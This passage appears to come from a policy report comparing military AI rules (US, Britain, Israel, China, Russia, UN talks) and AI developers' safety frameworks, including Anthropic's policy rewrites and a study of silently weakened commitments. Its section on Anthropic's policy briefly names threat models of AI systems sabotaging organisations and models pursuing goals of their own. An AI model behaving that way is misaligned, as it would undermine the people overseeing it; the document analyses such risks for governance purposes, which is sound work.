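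Tan agrees that autonomy may come to reside in a network rather than in any single weapon. A sceptic could reply that a missile and the program that picks its targets already form one weapon system under the existing text, so the Pentagon needs only to issue guidance. Bondar and Mande also want the military to field autonomy faster, but their case for urgency is uneven. They write that no one has fielded a drone with true end-to-end autonomy, and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

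The Senate's draft defence bill would instead forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to NOTUS. That would apply the directive's standard to Maven without calling it a weapon, but the bill does not specify what such judgment would involve in planning.

### Five seconds to decide

ARI wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule for a mission if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. ARI cites research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to gain a basic understanding of a situation, and that extra time helps noticeably until about seven seconds. Part of this evidence comes from a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars, and someone judging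 a blurred image under fire may need much longer.

ARI acknowledges that, besides time, operators need training, displays that show the reasons for a recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question recommendations. But five seconds does not fit well with ARI's own account of the Patriot accidents, in which the difference between automatic and manual modes becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less. Patriot itself would probably be exempt.

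The rule could easily fail to constrain operators who comply with it. If a screen disabled the approval button for five seconds per target, an operator who then pressed it every time could still approve 720 targets an hour. Five seconds would not have helped at Minab either, because finding out how a building is used takes far longer.

Others would object that the rule is too strict. Bondar and Mande argue that human operators cannot keep up with the data and pace of future wars. ARI itself calls the loss of communications the strongest operational case for autonomy. Commanders would need waivers for missions without radio contact, and if waivers became routine, the rule would change little. Congress would still learn from the notices how often weapons attacked without a human decision, which nobody outside the Pentagon can count today.

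### Records that would show human judgment

ARI describes automation bias, in which people trust a machine's output too readily, especially under time pressure. The rate at which approvers reject recommendations is the most obvious check, but it can mislead because it doesn't show how many errors they catch. Suppose two teams each receive 1,000 recommended targets, 50 of them wrong, and each team rejects 40, or 4%. The first team rejects 38 of the wrong targets and approves the other 12. The second team rejects at random, catching only 2 wrong targets and approving 48. To tell the teams apart, someone with better information would have to recheck a sample of both the approved and the rejected targets.

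Approval times need similar care. A team that exercises judgment should usually spend longer on doubtful targets than on clear ones, so the variation is more informative than the average. Other records would help to fill in the picture:

| Record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time from recommendation to approval | Whether anyone had time to check | A file can sit open unread, and earlier planning may not appear |
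| Sources the approver opened | Whether the approver looked beyond the software's summary | Opening a file is not the same as reading it |
| Date of the newest intelligence on the target | Whether the approver relied on old information | A recent report may repeat an old error |
| Rank of the approver | Whether authority has moved down the chain of command | A junior officer may know the area better |
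| Results of exercises with deliberately wrong targets | How many errors approvers catch | People may be more careful in an exercise |

The Pentagon does not appear to have published any of these records for Maven. Its unpublished investigation of the Minab strike may contain some of them, since investigators interviewed service members who took part, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Those interviews could show what the approver saw and how long the decision took.

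## Other countries' principles and their practice

Few governments publish a rule as detailed as Directive 3000.09, and hardly any release records of how their forces approve targets. But Britain, Israel, China and Russia have all made public statements about human control, and there is some evidence of what each one builds or uses. For each country, an observer needs to know what the government declared, what would violate that declaration, what the country is recorded as doing and how good the evidence is.

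### British rules and the reports on them

The British Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) commits the armed forces to five ethical principles for AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. These principles are too general to code, but the ministry turned them into duties with an instruction, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which separates what staff "must" do from what they "should" do.

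Under JSP 936, a project team must assess its system's ethical risk at the start, and the rating determines who approves the project. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks go to defence-wide committees. The army, navy or other organisation running the project can approve moderate and minor risks itself.

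The rating measures the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. Suppose a team builds software that recommends targets, and the team rates the risk without safeguards as severe. It then adds trained approvers and lowers the rating to moderate, so the project never reaches the second permanent secretary. If the approvers turn out to have no time to check targets, the moderate rating was wrong from the start. Outsiders cannot see how teams calculate the rating. According to *Supporting Resources*, a guide for project teams created with the ministry's research laboratory, the risk assessment toolkit is not available to the public.

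If severe harms are occurring or catastrophic risks are present, JSP 936 also requires staff to stop development or deployment until they can manage the risk. The ministry does not appear to have announced any such halt.

A breach of the instruction as a whole is harder to define. Its cover note describes it as an "aiming point or ideal end state" and directs teams that can't yet meet a requirement to plan how they will comply. A coder would have to decide in advance whether failing to meet a "must" counts as a breach when the team has such a plan.

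The Ministry of Defence has reported on its own progress. In May 2024, the army and the Submarine Delivery Agency told its ethics panel how they were putting the new rules into practice (*MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*, 2024). By October 2025, 17 defence organisations had each named a senior officer for responsible AI, and more than half had introduced ethics guidance and training, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The document summarises, at a high level, statements that the organisations wrote about themselves, and it describes implementation as "at a formative stage". It shows that they met some of the administrative requirements, but an outsider cannot tell from it whether the rules changed any weapon.

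JSP 936 requires staff to monitor a system's performance and to renew its assurance when a model changes, but CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* finds that this has not yet led to concrete contractual requirements. Without them, a supplier could refuse to provide the data needed for monitoring.

The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) criticised a different gap, a "say-do gap" in which ministers praised AI while the forces adopted very little of it. The committee left questions about lethal force to an earlier House of Lords inquiry, but its finding still matters here because a ministry that fields little AI will seldom have to apply its own AI rules. The committee also noted that the 2022 defence AI strategy had called for a formal response from every major part of the organisation within six months. Two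 and a half years later, it was unclear which parts had replied, and only the army had published a full AI strategy of its own.

In December 2023 the Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Britain therefore has no class of weapon that automatically triggers a senior review, though JSP 936 gives special attention to AI in "kinetic effects", meaning physical attack. The Digital Targeting Web may be a good test. In 2025 the ministry announced this project of more than £1 billion, which is meant to connect sensors with weapons by 2027. An observer would want to know its risk rating, who approved it and what they asked the team to change.

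### Israel and the Lavender reports

Israel's declared policy on AI targeting consists largely of statements by its army, several of them replies to journalists. In April 2024 the army told the Guardian that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law. An analyst who approved a target based only on the software's output would break that rule.

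The army was responding to an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news outlets that had interviewed six intelligence officers. The officers described a system called Lavender that marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The officers said the army had checked a sample and knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, and checking their sex would have removed few of them.

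The army denied using any AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of people its forces could attack. The two accounts differ more on what the analysts did than on what the software did. A database that combines sources can still produce a ranking, and the army would be following its own rule if someone then examined each name properly.

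Rosters and log-in times could help to settle how long each check took, but the army has released neither. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 checks take about 206 hours, which one person could finish in five or six weeks. At half an hour each, they take 18,500 hours.

The officers had direct knowledge and gave specific details that reflected badly on their own units, but they were anonymous, and nobody independent has inspected the system. Their testimony is strong enough to justify an inquiry, but a coder could not use it to judge any particular strike. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists Lavender as deployed, but the list is based on public data, so it is not separate confirmation.

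Lavender would not be an autonomous weapon under the US definition, because people order the strikes. Israel's Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that searches for radar signals and crashes into their source, comes much closer to meeting it. No analyst examines the particular radar the Harpy finds, so outsiders cannot learn how Israel controls such weapons from the army's assurance about analysts.

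### China's ban on a weapon nobody has built

In April 2018 China told the UN talks on autonomous weapons that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It did not propose to ban their development. In a paper for the same talks, it described such a weapon as having at least five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point in its task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
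- It kills regardless of conditions, circumstances or targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China's definition excludes any weapon that has an off switch or can distinguish a tank from a bus. Armies would have little use for a weapon they could neither stop nor aim. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, call China's criteria "technologically and logically implausible". Simmons-Edler and colleagues object more generally to definitions that require a system to evolve beyond human expectations, because such definitions exclude most weapons that armies have deployed or soon will.

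In 2022 China divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which have the same five characteristics, and "acceptable" ones, which humans can suspend at any time. Its declared policy remained about as undemanding as before, because China could build, buy and display any autonomous weapon without violating that policy. Only using one could be a breach, and China has not fought a major war since 1979.

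In practice, China's military has shown strong interest in autonomy. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 343 AI contracts among the 2020 purchases of the Chinese military and state-owned defence companies, including contracts for autonomous vehicles and automatic target recognition. Simmons-Edler and colleagues class the Jetank, an aircraft that carries a swarm of drones, and the JARI-USV-A, an uncrewed patrol ship, as demonstrated rather than deployed. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, the military displayed uncrewed aircraft, submarines and ground robots.

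Public tenders omit classified purchases, and a drone displayed in a parade reveals its size and shape but not its software. This evidence is a fairly good guide to what China wants to buy, but a poor one to how autonomous its weapons are. Better evidence of their autonomy would hardly help measure compliance, since almost nothing China might build would meet its definition of an autonomous weapon.

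### Russia and the recovered drones

Russia accepts in principle that humans should control weapons, but it argues that each state should choose the form of control. It also holds that existing humanitarian law covers autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia repeated this legal argument in November. A Russian commander would therefore break the declared policy only by using a weapon under no human control, and Moscow would decide what counts as control.

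Russia's proposed definition has another gap. In papers for the UN talks, Russia described an autonomous weapon as an uncrewed device "other than ordnance" that carries out missions without an operator. Ordnance includes bombs and missiles. A drone that destroys itself on its target is arguably a kind of missile, so Russia could claim that its most widely used attack drones are not autonomous weapons, no matter how they choose their targets.

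The best-documented case is the V2U, a small attack drone that Russia had used in the Sumy region by June 2025. In an analysis published that month, Ukraine's military intelligence agency said the drone can search for and select targets by itself. The agency found that it carries a Chinese-made computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module powerful enough to analyse video on board. The drone apparently navigates by comparing its camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, which helps when jamming blocks satellite signals.

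Ukraine is at war with Russia and has reason to stress the danger of Russian weapons and the foreign parts in them. But other engineers can check the list of the V2U's parts against photographs or captured drones, which makes it more reliable than a claim alone. The hardware shows what the drone could do, but not who chose the target in any given attack. An operator might have watched or intervened through its mobile-network modem.

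Software from an intact drone would be much stronger evidence. Engineers could run it in a laboratory, show it pictures of vehicles and see whether it starts an attack or waits for permission. Even then, operators might have used different settings in combat.

The evidence is weaker for the Lancet, an older Russian attack drone. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write only that it "reportedly" has autonomous targeting. The House of Commons Defence Committee found Russia's military AI harder to verify than Ukraine's, though it saw evidence that Russia used AI in munitions of this type to identify targets.

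### Shared promises and who checks them

NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) finds NATO's approach relatively similar to the Pentagon's principles. It also notes that the strategy aims to speed up AI adoption as well as promote responsible use.

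In 2022 NATO created a review board to develop, among other things, a certification standard based on the principles. Certification would be a check on practice if an independent body could refuse it. NATO does not appear to have published a certification result for any system, including the version of Maven, the US targeting software, that it bought in 2025. NATO acquired the software six months after setting out its requirements, and called this one of the fastest purchases in its history.

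The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, including Britain and Israel but not China or Russia. It calls for legal reviews, rigorous testing, training, senior oversight of the most consequential uses and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An early version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the text that states endorsed in November 2023 left this out.

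Endorsing states also promise to release "appropriate information" about how they implement the declaration. Of these shared commitments, this is the closest to a reporting duty, but it has no deadline or standard form and nobody checks the information, so a state could satisfy it with a press release.

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI in The Hague in 2023. The United States and China endorsed the first summit's general call to action. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed a more detailed "blueprint" and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country signed the final document, which encouraged states to share information about their oversight where national security allowed. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 countries attending supported the document.

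Countries may have dropped out because the texts became more demanding, which would fit Downs and colleagues' argument that states choose agreements that require little of them. But delegates in Spain told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some governments hesitant to sign. None of the summit texts is binding or provides for inspection.

### What the UN talks agreed in November 2026

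States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

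The conference instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide later whether it will be binding. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was cut during the last night. At about two in the morning, it still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three both had been removed. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the final wording is consistent with this account.

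A government that fights over a word probably expects to lose something by accepting it, so Russia's resistance is mild evidence that it thought binding rules might constrain it. The resistance may also have been purely procedural, since the head of Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), but she acknowledged that people could focus on its shortcomings. The new mandate gives the experts a deadline, but it doesn't require any state to report what it fields or to let anyone check.

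The experts' wording has also become looser. Hepworth and colleagues note that the group has moved from "meaningful human control" to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase makes agreement easier because each state can decide what its context requires, but it also makes breaches harder to identify, as "appropriate" does in the US directive.

### Legal reviews of new weapons

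Most countries already have a binding duty to review new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that study, develop, buy or adopt a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Britain, China and Russia. The United States and Israel are not, though the United States has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since 1974.

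Reviewers usually start by asking whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then consider whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can aim it at military targets and limit its effects. They may approve a weapon only for certain uses, such as attacks on ships far from civilian traffic. If a weapon picks its own targets, reviewers need test results from places like those where forces will use it. A review can go out of date when engineers retrain the software.

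Researchers generally count about 20 states that are known to conduct these reviews, little more than a tenth of the number of parties. The rest may be complying too, because Article 36 doesn't require states to disclose their reviews. Almost no state publishes its results, so a coder would have to mark most of the rest as unknown. Britain has described its procedure but does not release the findings.

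Targeting software may escape review. Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and lawyers disagree about whether a program that only recommends targets is one of these. If Israel were a party, its government could argue that Lavender was just a database and needed no review.

### One drone under five sets of rules

Suppose the United States, Britain, Israel, China and Russia all bought the same drone, which searches an area for tanks, picks one and dives onto it unless an operator calls it back. The United States would classify it as an autonomous weapon and require senior review. China's proposed ban would not cover it because an operator can stop it. Russia could call it ordnance. Britain would rate its remaining risk, and Israel's statements about analysts would not clearly apply. An observer who counted the cases that triggered each country's policy would record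 one for the United States and perhaps none for the others.

Comparing compliance rates between countries therefore favours whichever government wrote the narrowest definition. Applying one outside definition to every country would be fairer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose one covering any system that needs machine learning to work and contributes to decisions on lethal force, with or without human oversight. This definition would include Lavender, Maven and probably the V2U, but not the much simpler Harpy.

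A common definition would give the observer a proper list of cases, but the records would still be missing. At present, outsiders might have to mark nearly every British and Chinese case as unknown. The difference is that British organisations have to keep auditable evidence for their annual statements, so Parliament could ask for it.

| Country | What it declared | What would break it | Practice on record | Quality of evidence |
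|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Five principles, and duties under JSP 936 | Skipping a required approval, or failing to halt a dangerous system | Named officers, training and annual statements | Fair on procedures, poor on individual weapons |
| Israel | Analysts examine every target independently | Approving a target on the software's word alone | Officers' accounts of 20-second checks | Detailed but anonymous, and the army disputes it |
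| China | Support for a ban on using a narrowly defined class of weapon | Using a lethal weapon that nobody can stop and that has all the other listed traits | Contracts, demonstrations and parades | Fair on purchases, poor on software |
| Russia | Human control in a form each state chooses | Using a weapon under no human control at all | V2U and Lancet drones used in Ukraine | Good on V2U hardware, weak on who chose the targets |

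## What developers' safety frameworks promise and how they are revised

AI developers' safety frameworks resemble Directive 3000.09 more than the general principles most governments publish, because the frameworks tie specific actions to specific conditions. Developers also revise them often and usually leave old versions available, so an observer can trace a promise from one version to the next.

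### From a named danger to a decision

In most frameworks, the developer names a danger, sets a capability threshold, tests whether a model has crossed it, applies stronger safeguards or stops if it has, and records who decides. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, is a useful example because it contains all of these steps and some large exceptions.

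Anthropic's policy names four dangers. A model could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It could also replace the few specialists able to develop new ones. AI systems that organisations rely on heavily could commit sabotage. Finally, AI could speed up research so much that the other dangers arrive before anyone is ready.

Each danger has a capability threshold. Anthropic's models cross the threshold for automated research if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. They also cross it if AI progress doubles in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. The new pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also double the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Doubling means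 fitting two years of progress into one, so if a normal year brings a ninefold gain in computing power and efficiency combined, a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Anthropic tests its models and publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering the test results, the safeguards in place and its judgement of the remaining risk. It doesn't have to finish a report before each release, but when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model. If a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis.

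The response to a model crossing a threshold depends on the danger. For known biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. For automated research, it recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" that nobody, including a state-backed team or the developer's own staff, could use the model to cause a catastrophe. It does not promise to make that argument itself before going ahead. Its own plan consists of security research, detailed logs of AI development, alignment tests and similar work.

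Anthropic commits to delaying such a model in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, and it cannot yet show that the risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse. In any other case, it says it would "strongly consider" a pause, but it has not promised one.

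Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals already pose similar risks, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

Under Directive 3000.09, a weapon that needs senior review cannot go ahead until three senior officials approve it, whatever other countries are building. The directive's waivers are decided for particular weapons, whereas Anthropic's exceptions are part of the general rule. In both cases, the decision-makers work for the organisation that wants the product.

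Some of Anthropic's promises are easy to keep. For example, it promises either to keep its practices in line with those described in a Risk Report or to track and report noteworthy changes. It could therefore drop some safeguards, disclose this in the next report and still comply, though it also says it should try hard to prevent lasting changes from raising the risk significantly.

### Why the frameworks score low

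*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares the frameworks of twelve developers with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Researchers at SaferAI broke good practice down into 65 weighted criteria, such as whether a company defines how much risk it will accept, and scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion. Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33%, and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%.

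The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and the researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Comparing the developers with one another is fairer. A framework that combined the best current practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where the best combination reaches 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could probably close much of it by adopting the kinds of risk officers, committees and auditors that older industries use. In analysing and evaluating risk, even the best combination reaches only 39%, perhaps because nobody has good methods yet.

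These scores measure what the documents contain, so a company could score well while breaking its promises, or badly despite strict safety practices. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2 of its policy and does not apply to the current text.

Vague wording lowers a framework's score and also prevents outsiders from judging whether the company has complied. A company that says it "may consider" pausing cannot break that promise, and words such as "severe" and "acceptable" are as hard to check as "appropriate" is in the US directive. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If critics call the risk from a release unacceptable, the company can reply that its framework leaves that judgement to the company.

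It is much easier to judge whether a developer has kept a commitment when the commitment includes a numerical limit. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) quotes a 2025 framework from xAI, the developer of Grok, that allowed deployment only if a system was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The limit was not strict, but anyone who ran the test could check whether a system met it. In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general promise to decide whether each risk was acceptable, so a bad score on MASK would no longer show a breach.

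### Counting what developers leave unannounced

xAI published no explanation of that revision. Most developers publish some account of what they changed, such as a changelog or a blog post, and Zhu measured how much of each revision a reader could learn from the account alone.

The collection contains 43 versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with nine related documents. The 43 versions include files that a developer replaced without changing the version label. Only seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions in full. Four of the pairs were from xAI, which had published no account of any revision.

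The unit of coding is a commitment, which is any statement that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". For each commitment in the older text, the coder looks for a passage on the same subject in the newer text and marks the commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, or relocated to another document or to a list of recommendations. A commitment strengthened in one respect and weakened in another counts as weakened. New commitments count as additions.

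A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the commitment's scope
- its threshold or trigger
- who acts
- how strong the obligation is
- what the developer will disclose
- what follows from a given result

Removing an item from a list that begins with "including" is a material change because the old text guaranteed that item. Removing an item that followed "for example" is not material, and neither is rewording a commitment without changing its strength.

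The coder then asks whether someone who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account mentions the commitment or its general type but not how it changed, the change is partially announced. If the account does neither, the change is silent. With *P* partially announced changes, *S* silent ones and *M* material changes in all, the two rates are:

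Strict silent revision rate = (*S* + *P*) / *M*

Lenient silent revision rate = *S* / *M*

Microsoft's changelog shows why both rates are useful. In it, Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence" of the framework to fit regulation. The company had gone from discussing improvements every six months to doing so at least every twelve. A reader of the changelog would have known that the schedule had changed, but not that the discussions could become half as frequent. The strict rate counts this change as silent, and the lenient rate does not.

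### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0, which it called a comprehensive rewrite. Of the 69 commitments Zhu traced from the old text, Anthropic kept 9 without material change, strengthened 4, and weakened, removed or relocated 56. It also added 26 commitments, for a total of 86 material changes.

| Treatment in Anthropic's account | Number | Example |
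|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 | Anthropic no longer promises to pause training if its security falls behind its models |
| Partially announced | 31 | A fourfold increase in effective computing power no longer triggers a full assessment |
| Silent | 27 | Anthropic no longer promises to keep a list of other capabilities that may need stronger safeguards |

The strict rate is (27 + 31) / 86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27 / 86, or 31%. In an account of more than 14,000 words, Anthropic argued for a new approach but did not list the commitments that the approach affected. For example, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits to a separate compliance document, but its account did not connect those commitments to that document.

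Zhu's coding is sometimes generous to Anthropic. The company dropped a promise to delete a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in certain security situations. Zhu counts this change as announced because the account said Anthropic was adopting "more realistic unilateral commitments". A reader could tell from that phrase that Anthropic had dropped some strict promises, but would be unlikely to guess that this was one of them.

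Anthropic announced the most important change, the end of its unilateral promise to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic had begun to loosen that promise sixteen months before this announcement, in version 2.0 of October 2024. Under that version, if the required safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would "act promptly" to reduce the risk and could use interim measures. Zhu found no mention of this in the changelog, where Anthropic said the update maintained its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That claim was defensible because the interim measures had to provide the same level of assurance, but someone who followed only the announcements would have thought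 the promise was intact until 2026.

### The pattern across developers

The eight revisions that came with an account contain 392 material changes. Of these, 252 (64%) were silent on the strict reading and 118 (30%) on the lenient reading. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's latest revision to 86% for Microsoft's. Zhu excludes xAI's four revisions from these figures because they had no account to compare them with. Counting all 88 of their material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

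Across all twelve pairs, 230 of the 306 changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. The share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes. These counts don't show whether the new commitments make up for the lost ones, which depends on their content.

Developers were also less likely to make clear that they had weakened a commitment than that they had strengthened one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%, so developers mentioned both kinds of change about equally often. Google DeepMind, for instance, had a threshold for AI that substantially accelerated AI development, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. It replaced this with a substantial acceleration "from historical rates" and announced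 that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

Zhu sees the gap as a sign of decoupling, because an organisation that displays rules to outsiders has reason to describe its gains more clearly than its losses. The lenient result makes this explanation less certain. The people who write changelogs may know the new measures best because they have just worked on them.

Longer accounts of a revision did not seem to be much more complete. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unannounced, but eight revisions are too few to be sure. The most reliable account is a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, though not for version 3.0. In the small revision from 3.0 to 3.1, which Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries left two of them unannounced.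 Zhu coded four of the five changes as weakenings, whereas Anthropic (2026) wrote on its policy page that the two main updates in 3.1 did not significantly change the policy's substance.

### How far to trust the counts

The main weakness of *Silent Revision* is that no human coded the changes independently of Zhu, who also designed the codebook. Claude models helped with the first coding and ran all the reliability checks, and two of the eight revisions used to calculate the silent rates are by Anthropic, Claude's developer. There is no sign that this affected the results, but having human coders with no connection to the project repeat the coding would settle the question.

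The models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but less on whether a developer had announced a change. Two models that had not taken part in the first coding reached a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.6 with Zhu's codes, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff requires for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreement was about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

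The lenient rate is less reliable than the strict one. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Many changes were reclassified from silent to partially announced, which lowers only the lenient rate. Counting each section of a framework once, instead of each commitment, lowers the strict rate to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

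Each change also counts equally, so if a developer announced its three most important changes but not seven trivial ones, 70% of its changes would count as silent. There is no comparable figure for other industries, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high. The rates describe what a reader can learn and are not evidence that anyone meant to hide something.

### Anthropic's case for version 3.0

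Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused to improve its safeguards while the others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. The one that paused could also lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

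The argument is sound within limits. If five equally risky developers were racing and one paused, the total risk might fall by a fifth, or by less if its customers moved to a careless rival. The case for pausing is stronger for a developer with a long lead, and Anthropic still promises to delay in that situation, but only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic warns in the policy that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and it has no commitment to delay when it is unsure.

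The argument is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's belief that rivals copy its good practices. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which other companies adopt responsible practices partly because they compete for the same staff. If that works, a unilateral promise reduces risk by more than Anthropic's own share. Anthropic could answer that rivals will copy a testing method more readily than a pause, because they could lose their position by pausing. That seems right, but it is a reason to keep the promises that put a company at less of a disadvantage.

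Some of the promises that Anthropic dropped were easy to keep. Keeping a list of worrying capabilities takes little work and does not depend on what competitors do, so the collective action problem doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped that promise. It explains the removal of the promise to pause much better. Anthropic's Risk Reports must now explain how the company chooses which dangers to assess, which may serve much the same purpose as the list. If it does, Anthropic could have said so in a sentence.

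The timing of the rewrite fits an honest developer, but it also fits one that wanted to avoid keeping its old promises. On 10 February, two weeks earlier, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Crossing it would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, and the company was already publishing similar reports. When it announced the rewrite, Anthropic said it wanted to restructure the policy before it reached higher levels. It therefore changed the rules before they applied and explained why.

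Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky defended the rewrite on different grounds in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post from the day of the release. He wrote that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. Version 2.2 did say that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, so readers who took the promise to pause as absolute had missed an exception. This exception makes the rewrite less of a reversal, but it also means the old promise gave less assurance than many people thought.

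A developer that loosens its safety promises does not always act less cautiously. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in late November 2026. Amodei still considers a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the industry to slow down.

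### Whether developers should be free to revise

Developers have good reason to revise their frameworks, because they wrote the first ones before they knew which tests would work or which dangers would come first. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one set of tests three days after its three-month deadline. Version 2.0 of its policy extended the interval to six months, because the shorter deadline had made teams test often rather than well. Anthropic's review also found that tests in one area were not designed to show a safety margin the old policy required. Anthropic said its methods could not yet measure such a margin with confidence, and the new policy asked for informal estimates instead.

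Both explanations are plausible. But in both cases Anthropic missed a requirement and then relaxed it, and a developer that always did this would never be out of compliance for long. Being three days late is a weak reason to double an interval, so the argument depends on whether quality improved. An observer could check this by comparing test results published before and after the change.

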